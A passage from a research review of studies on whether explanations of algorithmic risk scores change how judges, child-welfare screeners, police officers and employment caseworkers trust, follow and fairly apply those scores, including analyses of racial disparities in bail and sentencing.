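Suppose McGrath missed exactly two court dates, one of them because he was in hospital. A judge who didn't want to count that one could see that without it the system would have recommended only a monthly phone call. The list also shows a sharp cutoff at age 23. McGrath turned 23 a month before his arrest, so if the police had arrested him five weeks earlier, with the same record, the system would have recommended electronic monitoring or home detention.

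In the main part of the session, the judge read the charge, the risk factors, the scores and the recommendation, and chose a level from A to F. The judge then saw the counterfactuals and chose again. This order makes it possible to compare the same judge's choices on the same case with and without the counterfactuals, which is more informative than comparing two groups of four judges. But someone who has just defended a decision aloud may not want to change it a minute later. Judges who saw the counterfactuals and the recommendation together might have reacted differently.

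### Misread, then ignored

The judges almost always mistook the counterfactuals for new information about the defendant. One judge saw a counterfactual with one missed court date instead of two and asked whether the defendant now had only one. When a counterfactual included a pending charge, the same judge asked what the charge was. The charge was hypothetical, and the PSA treats all pending charges the same, however serious they are.

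Lists with changes in both directions, like McGrath's, were particularly confusing, because a defendant's record can't become both better and worse. One judge asked whether the defendant was "the less one" or "the more one". Another said they were at an impasse.

Some judges changed their decisions because of this mistake. One realised partway through that their answers should have been the same before and after each explanation, but could no longer remember their earlier answers. In an ordinary survey, these changes would have looked like evidence that judges were using the explanations. In a real court, the same mistake could lead a judge to detain a defendant over a conviction that existed only in the explanation, which Yacoby and colleagues point out would probably violate the defendant's right to due process.

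When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges stopped considering them. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" Another kept their decision and felt even surer of it.

After four judges had reacted this way, the researchers wondered whether their instructions were the cause. They had deliberately not told these judges how to use the explanations, to avoid influencing them. For the other four, they added a live presentation with suggested uses, such as checking what the system would recommend if the judge gave less weight to missed court dates. They also asked these judges to explain the counterfactuals back to them, and nearly all explained them well. The screens labeled the changes as hypothetical, and the task was to decide about the same defendant. Even so, when they reached the cases, these judges also mistook the changes for facts,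 and they largely ignored them after being corrected.

One judge could imagine a counterfactual mattering if a single change moved the recommendation by several levels. The judge would then wonder why the PSA was so sensitive and worry that the original recommendation was "not restrictive enough". The doubt about the PSA is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that the original recommendation was too lenient. For example, McGrath's recommendation would jump from D to F if he had another charge pending, but treating him more strictly for that reason would penalise him for a charge that nobody has brought.

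In the judge's other, more promising example, a defendant missed court more than two years ago but has since gone through treatment and turned his life around. If his lawyer showed this at a hearing, the judge could discount the missed court dates and use the counterfactual to see what the PSA would recommend without them. The judge expected to do this only in individual cases, in a courtroom with lawyers present, and not when deciding on paper, but the study included no such hearings.

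### Legal training, a confusing screen or good sense?

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that the judges struggled because of their legal training, not because they lacked training in statistics. Law students learn to ask, for example, whether the plaintiff in a negligence case would still have been hurt if the defendant had taken more care. Such questions change what someone did in the case. The explanations instead changed facts already fixed at the time of the arrest, such as age and earlier convictions, to show how the model works. A judge used to questions about conduct could easily mistake an altered record for a different defendant's.

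The study did not test this hypothesis, which would require comparing judges with people who do similar work without legal training, perhaps pretrial officers. One of the researchers' own examples counts against it. In an employment discrimination case, a judge may have to ask whether a manager would have made the same decision if the plaintiff's race or gender had been different. That question changes a fact about a person to find out how a decision-maker reasons, much as a counterfactual explanation does for a model. If judges can do this in discrimination cases, the difficulty may lie less in the type of reasoning than in the task, because a discrimination case requires the judge to evaluate the manager's reasoning, while a bail hearing requires the judge to evaluate the defendant rather than the PSA.

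Poor design could also explain the initial confusion. The screen labelled the changes "Option 1", "Option 2" and so on, as if they were alternatives to choose from. It also described them in the present tense, saying that the recommendation "decreases" if a factor "changes". The procedure may have added to the confusion. Judges usually reconsider a decision when new facts emerge, so being asked to decide again could suggest that there were new facts.

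All the judges could eventually read the screen well enough to answer three comprehension questions correctly, though half needed a second attempt at one because they had looked at the wrong line. Yacoby and colleagues accept that another design or longer training might have led to different behaviour. But bad design explains the misreading better than it explains why judges later ignored counterfactuals they understood.

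They may have been right to do so. McGrath missed at least two court dates, and what the PSA would have recommended if he had missed only one is not evidence of whether he will turn up next time. A counterfactual is most useful when a judge has reason to discount a fact, perhaps because the record is wrong or the defendant had a good excuse. The invented cases included no testimony or lawyers' arguments, so the judges had little reason to doubt anything in them.

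A model's sensitivity can still be relevant, but only if the judge gives its recommendation some weight. A judge who knows that McGrath is only a month past an age cutoff has reason to treat the recommendation as approximate, because a 23-year-old is hardly less risky than he was a month earlier.

### What the judges said about the PSA

The judges first decided each case without an explanation, so they also described how they used the PSA alone. They typically looked at the class of charge and the violence flag, scanned the risk factors for anything unusual, and then turned to the recommendation. Several said the scores mattered less to them than the details of the case. One never looked at the recommendations when deciding cases in court and considered the PSA invalid for domestic violence cases. Another would probably hold someone accused of a sexual offence on a high bond even if the PSA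 recommended release.

One judge objected that a defendant aged 20 or younger with no criminal history had a score of 2 for new criminal activity. The judge apparently thought the score counted the current charge, but Yacoby and colleagues think it probably reflected the defendant's age. A feature attribution, or even the PSA's published points table, would have cleared up the misunderstanding. A counterfactual might not have, because it shows what would change the recommendation, not why the score is 2.

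Some judges who played down the PSA also described deferring to it. One who relied mostly on the case details would accept the recommendation when the score was 1 or 6, and examine the individual risk factors when it was 3, 4 or 5. Another put the risk factors first but would follow a recommendation close to their own view for consistency.

A third judge believed that judges had been told to follow the PSA's recommendations so that researchers could evaluate it. One of the paper's authors had attended the training and heard a weaker message, that judges kept full discretion but nobody could evaluate the PSA if they never followed it. So officials may feel obliged to follow a tool even when the formal rules leave the decision to them.

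Judges' accounts of their own reasoning are not very reliable evidence. Yacoby and colleagues note that judges may play down a tool's influence because they see it as a threat to their autonomy and status. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between words and behaviour among 1,019 people with experience in law enforcement or legal work. Participants estimated how likely defendants were to commit another felony, received advice and could then revise their estimates. They gave about 6% more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from an experienced judge, though many expressed distrust of algorithms. One participant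 who had changed their predictions to match the algorithm's completely wrote that algorithms weren't very reliable for human behaviour. Fewer than 3% of the participants were judges, and the experiment did not test explanations.

This gap leaves two ways to understand why the judges ignored the counterfactuals. If the PSA really had little influence on them, explaining its recommendation could hardly have changed much. If it influenced them more than they realised, the judges were dismissing information about something that affected their decisions.

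The judges' focus on the charge may also cause errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a comparison of real bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. Judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the current charge was minor, and tended to treat low-risk defendants as high-risk when the charge was serious. An explanation of the PSA would not correct this, because it describes only how the tool weighs a case.

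### How much eight judges can show

The study shows that experienced users of a tool can misread an explanation in a way that would be dangerous in court. It also suggests that this mistake is common with this design. If only two-thirds of judges were prone to it, the chance of seeing it in all eight judges in a random sample would be about 4%. However, these judges were not a random sample. The researchers approached some directly and found others through people they already knew or had recruited, and all were willing to spend an hour discussing the PSA.

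The evidence that explanations have no effect on decisions is weaker. The judges completed only about 35 cases in total, all involving men charged with non-violent offences. The defendants were invented, so nobody's liberty depended on the answers, and there are no later outcomes to show whether ignoring the counterfactuals made the decisions better or worse. A larger online experiment tested explanations of pretrial scores, but its 559 participants were laypeople, so it doesn't show how judges respond to them.

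### Research since 2022

A brief search found no later study that tested explanations with sitting judges in any country. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review discusses none either, and identifies judges' responses to AI advice in general as a major research gap. Some recent work examines how judges use risk scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) uses qualitative data from four large US criminal courts to examine how concerns about legitimacy affect that use. Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025), in *Legal and Criminological Psychology*, look at why judges may not follow the scores.

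Studies of explanations in legal settings have used people other than judges as participants. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) collected legal scholars' views on several types of explanation through a questionnaire and interviews. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations in parole decisions with 48 people recruited online.

Researchers could not yet run a study like the one on the PSA with some tools for judges. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges that can predict how a case will end. ADELE gives users a general account of how it works but can't explain a particular prediction.

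Yacoby and colleagues recommend designing explanations around how users already reason. They suggest letting judges ask about a specific change, such as a missed court date with a good excuse, instead of giving them a long list of changes. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) proposes explanations built like legal arguments, with claims, supporting reasons and exceptions that could overturn the conclusion. It hypothesises that these explanations would suit courts but does not test this on judges.

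*FÆRDXEL* (2024) describes a Danish system that applies traffic law to the facts of a case and explains its conclusions. The researchers tried it on one court case in consultation with the sitting judge, and it reached the same conclusions as the judge about which laws the defendant had broken. They did not test whether its explanations affected the judge's decision. They noticed that most of the trial was about which facts the evidence could establish, and suggested using the system to compare different versions of a case. Those counterfactuals would involve facts still in dispute, so the judge would have a reason to ask what follows if one turns out to be false.

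## Do explanations change how far officials trust and follow a recommendation?

Explanations probably don't much change how far officials trust and follow a recommendation, although the evidence is thin. In an experiment with Dutch police officers, explanations had no significant effect on trust. Child-welfare screeners in Colorado found one kind of explanation very helpful, but nobody measured whether it changed their decisions. In both studies, officials tended to trust advice that matched what they already thought. This tendency can be sensible, although researchers often treat it as a bias, and it doesn't account for everything officials do with advice.

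### What child-welfare screeners wanted to see

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score like the one in Grimon and Mills's trial.

The researchers first watched three teams each decide seven to nine past cases with the score alone. The teams tended to disregard the score when it conflicted with their intuition. One team, asked whether a score had made them reconsider, said no, they were just "surprised it is that low". But another team said a high score had made them look at the family's history again, which is close to what Grimon and Mills think happened in their trial. One team also wished they knew how the model had arrived at the score.

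The researchers then designed five kinds of explanation and asked the screeners about each.

| Explanation | What it shows | Screeners' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Factor contributions | facts that raised or lowered this child's score, and by how much, calculated with SHAP | the one that interested them most |
| Sandbox | how the score would change if some facts were different | people might mistake it for advice or for cause and effect |
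| Similar cases | what happened to past children with similar records | could lead to biased or self-fulfilling decisions |
| Factor importance | which facts matter most to the model in general | too much to read during a decision, but useful in training |
| Factor distributions | records of past children with the same score, and how many of them the agency removed from home | too much to read during a decision, but useful in training |

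Factor contributions suited the way screeners already worked. They spent five to ten minutes on a case, much of it weighing "risk factors" against "protective factors", and they asked to see the two listed side by side. The sandbox is a kind of counterfactual explanation, and the screeners' worry about it resembles the confusion that Yacoby and colleagues later saw among judges.

Next, 13 screeners tested every explanation except similar cases, which the researchers had dropped. Twelve data or social scientists with no screening experience had already done the same test. Each person worked through up to seven cases, decided whether to investigate each one and said which explanations had helped.

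| Explanation | Screeners found it helpful | Non-experts found it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Factor contributions | 91.8% of cases | 90.7% of cases |
| Factor distributions | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Factor importance | 0% | 0% |

The preference for factor contributions is very strong, but the layout may account for part of it. The software opened on that page by default, and busy people may not have looked much further. The non-experts liked the page just as much, even though they had no habit of listing risk and protective factors.

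Zytek and colleagues measured trust and reliance only by asking participants about them. Non-experts said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46% of cases, compared with 16% for screeners. One non-expert had no idea what was going on in a case and deferred to the model completely. People who had less of an opinion of their own apparently relied on the score more.

Screeners also wrote down what had made them trust the model more or less. The most common single reason for trusting it, given in 10 of 41 answers, was that the score agreed with their intuition. But 21 answers mentioned the page of factor contributions. That page could also make people doubt the model. One participant saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered a child's score considerably, and couldn't imagine how that would protect a child.

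Everyone in these tests saw the explanations, so the tests can't show how much the screeners would have trusted the score alone. To protect privacy, the researchers combined real descriptions of alleged abuse with computer-generated records. The two sometimes contradicted each other, which may have caused some of the distrust. There were also no real outcomes to show whether the decisions were good.

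The tests provide little evidence that explanations help officials correct a model's errors. Zytek and colleagues saw no screener use explanations for this purpose. Screeners who thought the model was wrong about a case tended to disregard the model altogether.

### Police officers and advice that fits their judgement

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) randomly varied whether officials saw an explanation. In a 2021 online survey, 124 Dutch police officers read up to three invented scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of two places to wait for them. The officers then chose between the two places.

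The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which of the two places fitted professional judgement. After a cash machine robbery, for example, offenders almost always escape by fast car on a highway, so officers would expect to wait near it. The system recommended either the place that fitted or the other one, with or without a short explanation, such as that robbers often flee by the highway. The officers taking part rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

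| Recommended place | Trust without explanation | Trust with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 | −0.01 |
| Goes against it | 4.73 | 4.98 | +0.25 |

In the main analysis, officers trusted advice that fitted their judgement 0.38 points more than advice that didn't. Explanations raised trust by 0.13 points, which is not statistically significant, and their effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of advice.

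Selten and colleagues conclude that officers' prior knowledge matters far more than explanations. This conclusion is too strong, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations runs from −0.13 to +0.40, and the upper end is as large as the estimated effect of agreement. The experiment does make a large effect unlikely, at least for explanations like these, which gave officers little new information. An explanation with new information, for instance that a traffic camera had just recorded the car, might have had a larger effect.

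The article also exaggerates when it says that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm what they already think. Even unexplained advice that went against professional judgement got an average rating above the midpoint of the scale.

The researchers measured reliance by recording whether officers chose the recommended place. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of choosing it. If one officer had a 70% chance of following the advice, an officer with one more point of trust would have about a 75% chance. If trust caused this difference, the 0.13 points of trust added by an explanation would raise the 70% chance by less than one percentage point. But the researchers didn't vary trust itself, and none of their three hypotheses was directly about whether officers followed advice more often when it came with an explanation.

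We can't tell from these results how many officers would have picked the recommended place anyway. The researchers included a group that got no recommendation, but left it out of the analysis because it didn't help test their hypotheses. This matters because agreement with a recommendation can easily look like reliance on it, as it did in Dane County.

### When is it a bias to trust advice that agrees with you?

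Selten and colleagues interpret their result as confirmation bias, but a rational officer would also trust advice more when it matched her own judgement. Suppose she and the system each pick the better of two places 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, both are right in 49 and both are wrong in 9, so when they agree, the system is right 84% of the time. In the other 42 cases they disagree, and the system is right only half the time.

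To demonstrate bias, researchers would have to show that officers' trust falls more than it should when the system disagrees with them. That requires knowing how accurate the officers and the system are, which couldn't be measured because the police scenarios had no correct answer.

An officer who follows only advice that matches her own view gains nothing from a system that is better than she is. If the system were right 80% of the time, it would be right in 24 of the 38 cases in which the two disagreed, but she would still be right only 70% of the time, the same as without it. The habit would also protect her from a system that was right only 40% of the time, because her accuracy would stay at 70%.

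Following a prediction more readily when it matches a stereotype is a clearer sign of bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), whose work Selten and colleagues build on, gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more inclined to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Again, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

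Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence in a third experiment, which they ran with Dutch civil servants. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but hard to check, and the evidence for selective adherence is therefore weakest among the people who make such decisions. None of the three experiments tested explanations.

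### Catching wrong advice

Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, tested whether people notice when an algorithm is wrong. Most of the participants were master's students on programmes that prepare people for government work, and only a few were civil servants, although the article's subtitle refers to decision-making in government.

Participants granted or refused 30 applications for asylum or residence in the Netherlands, using simplified versions of the immigration service's rules. They decided without an algorithm, with advice from business rules, or with advice from machine learning. Business rules are explicit instructions that programmers write to reflect the law, and participants could look up which rules had led to a recommendation. The machine-learning system gave a recommendation and a level of certainty but no reasons.

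| Average correct decisions out of 30 | No algorithm | Machine learning | Business rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Non-experienced" participants | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| "Experienced" participants | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

The researchers classified international students as experienced because they had applied for a Dutch visa themselves. The 3.3-point difference between the two groups is therefore weak evidence of whether experienced caseworkers are better at catching errors. It may reflect what applicants learn about the rules, or other differences between international and Dutch students.

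Business rules had an advantage over machine learning of 1.15 decisions out of 30, which Janssen and colleagues attribute to the rules' transparency. They ran a significance test only across all three conditions together, but if the groups were independent, their figures imply a p-value of about 0.03 for this difference, which is modest evidence. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of explanation, because only the machine-learning system gave a level of certainty. A cleaner test would have shown participants the same recommendation with and without the rules behind it.

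Janssen and colleagues did not measure trust, but their results limit how much participants could have over-relied on the recommendations. Of the 30 recommendations, 15 were wrong. With machine learning, participants made 5.35 mistakes on average. Even if every mistake came from following a wrong recommendation, they overrode on average at least 64% of the wrong ones with machine learning and at least 72% with business rules.

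Participants did better with advice that was right half the time than with no advice, even though such advice is no more accurate than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. Perhaps the displayed rules reminded them of the law, or the odd recommendations made them check more carefully. People may well check less when a system is right nine times out of ten.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines real decisions by child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from a period when the county's tool sometimes displayed miscalculated scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is evidence that they relied on the tool appropriately without explanations.

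Interviews and observations at the same agency by Kawakami and colleagues (2022) suggest how workers decided how far to rely on the score. They compared it with details of the case that the model did not have, and with what they believed the model could and couldn't do. They also knew that the model predicted something different from what they were trying to decide. But pressure from the organisation affected their reliance too, so workers who followed a score did not necessarily believe it.

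### A list of factors that caseworkers could not use

The Swedish Public Employment Service has given caseworkers a recommendation and an explanation since 2020, when it launched a support programme called Prepare and Match. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* analyses how the service explains its decisions, extending work by Berman and colleagues (2024) on whether the system is trustworthy.

The system uses a neural network to estimate the chance that the jobseeker will find work within six months, based on 26 kinds of information about the person and data about their postal area. It then applies cutoffs to this estimate and the length of the current unemployment spell to classify the jobseeker as too near the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far away.

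The caseworker sees the recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors. Length of unemployment always comes first, and the system ranks the others with LIME, a feature-attribution method that approximates a complicated model with a simpler one around a single case. The ranking shows how important each factor was but not the direction of its effect.

Suppose the system rates Marta "suitable" and lists her age and district near the top of its explanation. Her caseworker can't tell whether her age kept her from being rated "too near" or the vacancies in her district kept her from being rated "too far". The caseworker also can't see how close Marta was to either cutoff. The service sets the cutoffs partly according to its resources and sometimes changes them, and LIME does not explain them.

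In a 2021 evaluation by Bennmarker and colleagues, caseworkers complained that the system was hard to understand. One said that after a refusal "one cannot really understand what tilts the scale". Officials also called the system a black box, even though it came with an explanation.

Caseworkers had limited room to contest the output. The service told them to follow the recommendation in most cases and not to edit the reasons that the system wrote for the jobseeker. The letter giving those reasons carries the caseworker's signature and refers to "our assessment", so a jobseeker would probably assume that the caseworker wrote it. Caseworkers who rarely depart from a system under such instructions do not necessarily trust it. Rambjer's data show that some caseworkers overrode the service's algorithm, but not whether the list of factors influenced them.

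Employment consultants in Estonia seem to want explanations for a different purpose, to help them get clients into jobs. *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop with five consultants who regularly use OTT, a tool that predicts whether a client will find work within 180 days and already listed the factors that influenced the prediction. The consultants designed screens with detailed feedback and suggestions for helping clients find work. As with Marta's certificate, though, a predictive model can't show whether following such a suggestion would help. The workshop did not test whether the designs would change trust or reliance.

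### What agreement doesn't explain

Officials in Dane County and Fribourg changed some decisions when they saw the tool's output, so they did not only follow advice they already agreed with. An official's own view clearly matters, but it is only one influence on their decisions.

How firmly the official holds that view may matter. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, found automation bias as well as anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to a suggestion one has just seen. Time pressure appeared to strengthen the pull of the AI's advice. People with more professional experience relied on the advice less, which fits the difference between experts and non-experts in the *Sibyl* tests, but *Stuck on Suggestions* warns that they may also underuse accurate advice. Doctors reading tissue samples are not caseworkers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

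The size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The effect of accountability may depend on what officials have to answer for. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, perhaps because people check a decision more carefully when they must justify it. But in Fribourg, if Arni and Körtner are right, caseworkers responded to the forecasts because supervisors could hold the results against them.

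An explanation gives officials something besides the score to compare with their own view. They may agree with a score but find the reasons for it odd, as the *Sibyl* participant did with the missing dates of birth. The Portuguese counsellors' confidence fell when an explanation listed nothing they seemed to consider important. The average effect in the police experiment was small, but it could have differed between cases in a similar way.

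Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, argue that whether explanations lead to appropriate reliance in law enforcement depends on the person, the task and the organisation. Ideally, they write, an explanation helps an officer decide whether to follow a recommendation, reject it or cross-check it. Participants in the police experiment and the one by Janssen and colleagues could not cross-check, because they had to choose between two answers. Some of Janssen's participants found this annoying, and some gave up. In a real office, an explanation might be most useful when it prompts an official to phone someone and check whether the record is right.

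Explanations seem to affect the public differently. In two experiments reported in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased citizens' trust in police recommendations and behaviour that reflects trust. Citizens usually have no professional judgement to compare the advice with, which could explain why they responded when Dutch officers did not. But the second experiment alone had 1,005 participants, so it could detect effects that the study of officers would have missed.

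The kind of explanation did not change the overall result, and the researchers suggest that people may simply appreciate the government's effort to explain itself. If officials reacted the same way, explanations would make them trust bad recommendations as readily as good ones.

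## Do explanations make decisions fairer?

The main reason to expect explanations to make decisions fairer is that an official can correct an unfair score only if she knows what makes it unfair. A pretrial tool that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013 shows how this might work. In the tool's points table, which McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?*, defendants got 2 points if they had no verified local address or had lived in the area for less than a year, and 1 point if they had no verified means of support. A total of 14 or more meant high risk. Judges were told only whether the risk was low, moderate or high.

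A defendant might score 14 points, 3 of them for housing and income. An explanation would show the judge that someone with the same criminal history but stable housing and an income would have scored 11, which is moderate risk. She might decide that the court shouldn't penalize him for being poor, and treat him as a moderate risk.

This depends on four steps, each of which can fail. The explanation has to expose the unfair factor, and the judge has to notice it, be right that it is unfair, and change her decision in the right direction.

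Developers usually leave race out of risk tools, so an explanation can't list it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) point out that the facts it does list, such as earlier convictions, may reflect unequal policing and prosecution as much as crime. An explanation that lists "two prior convictions" doesn't show how heavily the police patrolled the defendant's neighbourhood. Explanations may also be less accurate for one group than for another. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini and Erdogan (2025) tested widely used feature-attribution methods on five language models and found significant gender differences in how faithfully the explanations reflected what the models had done. Risk scores use much simpler data, so their explanations may not have this problem.

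Showing a factor clearly in an explanation doesn't help if officials ignore it, and the judges Yacoby and colleagues interviewed ignored explanations they understood.

Officials who do notice a sensitive factor may be wrong to object to it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a tool that scores women the same way as men can overestimate women's risk of reoffending. If a judge saw that being female had lowered a defendant's score and cancelled that reduction to treat men and women equally, the score would become less accurate and harsher on women.

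It can be just as hard to know which way to correct a rating. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, describe an algorithm that the Austrian employment service piloted in 2018 but never put into regular use. It predicted lower chances of finding work for women, and it counted care responsibilities only against women. Jobseekers with medium chances were to get regular support, those with high chances were to get less, and those with low chances were to be referred to another facility. If an explanation shows that a woman rated "medium" would have been rated "high" as a man, a counsellor who corrects the rating reduces her support. For a woman rated "low", the same upward correction might restore regular support.

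### Equal scores, unequal decisions

A tool can score two groups alike and still lead to unequal decisions. Suppose it gives 100 white and 100 Black defendants the same spread of scores and predicts equally well for both groups. It recommends detention for 30 people in each group, but judges override its recommendations differently for white and Black defendants.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
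|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 30 | 30 |
| Judge releases them anyway | −9 | −3 |
| Judge detains despite a recommendation of release | +7 | +14 |
| **Detained** | **28** | **41** |

The total number of overrides is almost the same, 16 for white defendants and 17 for Black defendants, but their direction differs.

Suppose the court now adds an explanation showing that some people in both groups crossed the cutoff only because they had no fixed address. Judges respond by releasing 6 more white defendants and 2 more Black defendants, which leaves 22 white and 39 Black defendants detained. Both groups are better off, but the gap has grown from 13 people to 17. If the judges had excused a missing address for the same number of people in each group, the gap would have stayed at 13. An explanation narrows the gap only if it leads judges to release more additional Black defendants than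 white ones.

### What officials' discretion does to disparities

Studies of real decisions confirm that overrides matter for fairness, though these studies concern scores and recommendations, not explanations.

In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began using a risk score when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies. A low-risk score came with a recommendation to keep the defendant out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just inside the low-risk cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just outside it, so judges did respond to the recommendations. But they followed fewer than half of them.

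Judges' overrides helped young defendants. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Use of the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, the increase was 15 points.

The results for race are less reassuring. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities statewide, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. This harsher sentencing resembles the invented example, and it also appears in the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024).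 According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of that version, departures from the tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

Kentucky is a clearer case of a recommendation helping one group more than another. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared the change in bail decisions for these defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. In about 142,000 cases, the recommendation raised the share without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, white and Black defendants with the same risk scores had fared about equally.

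If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of this gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less, for Black and white defendants alike. When Albright allowed for each judge's overall response to the law, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges less political cover in racially mixed places. If so, explaining each defendant's score would do little about the gap, because it comes from how safe judges feel about being lenient.

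The recommendation may not account for the whole effect, because the law also required judges to consider the risk category, which some had probably ignored before. The finding on race also comes only from the 2024 version of the paper, since the later version, Albright (2025), has no section on race.

Discretion had the opposite effect among child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistaken recommendations. Consistent with this, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* had earlier found that screeners' willingness to follow the tool in the same county did not differ by race in a way that would add to past injustice.

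However, Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the tool alone. The comparison shows that the county was right to leave the decision to people, but it doesn't show that the tool made their decisions fairer than they were without it.

Large racial effects in either direction may be unusual. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of 21 articles on criminal justice tools (Lawson and colleagues, 2024). The review found little evidence of unequal effects by race or ethnicity, but few of the studies were of high quality.

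### Experiments that added an explanation

Researchers have used online experiments with laypeople to test whether explanations change any of this. Many of these experiments are modelled on Green and Chen (2019), a study of pretrial risk. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of that study, seeing a risk score reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants but had racially uneven effects for high-risk defendants. Green and Chen also found that explanations and feedback did not improve people's predictions.

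In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) used the same approach to compare types of explanation. Each of 559 participants read 30 profiles of real defendants, including their race, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each defendant was to commit another crime before trial. One group saw only the profiles, another group also saw a model's score, and four groups saw the score with an explanation. The model used age, criminal record and current charge, but not race or gender.

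The researchers scored predictions by their squared error, then calculated what percentage of the gap between unaided participants and the model each group closed. A group that always copied the model would have reached 100%.

| What participants saw | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Score | 56% |
| Score and all factors that raised or lowered it (SHAP) | 54% |
| Score and the top factor in each direction (SHAP) | 47% |
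| Score and three varied counterfactuals | 45% |
| Score and three counterfactuals that changed only age, prior convictions or severity of charge | 38% |

All four explanations did slightly worse than the score alone, and none significantly reduced the difference between participants' false positive rates for Black and white defendants.

Two of the explanations had some success on other measures. Participants who saw the full list of factors could tell, to some extent, whether the model had been fair in the cases they had seen, and those who saw varied counterfactuals could tell how accurate it had been. But these were the only successes in the 20 tests Ibrahim and colleagues ran of whether people could judge themselves or the model, or adjust to its fairness. At the usual 5% level, 20 tests produce one false alarm on average, so the two successes could easily be luck.

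If the result for the full list of factors is real, these participants noticed unfairness but relied on the model no less when it had been unfair in their cases. The argument for explanations would then fail at this step, because it assumes that people who notice unfairness will act on it.

Varied counterfactuals also improved participants' predictions when the model was wrong. But these participants were no more accurate overall than those who saw only the score, so they probably did worse when the model was right. People who paid less attention to the model would show the same pattern, so the result doesn't establish that participants could catch its errors.

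Participants adjusted for race, but the adjustment didn't depend on the explanations' content. Every group that saw a score lowered it more, on average, for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 points with the score alone and 0.59 points with varied counterfactuals. One participant had assumed from the start that the algorithm was racist and marked down its scores for Black defendants, an approach that can't identify which individuals' scores are too high. Another thought the algorithm had scored similar defendants of different races differently, although race wasn't an input to the model and anyone with the same record, age and charge got the same score.

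### Which words the explanation highlights

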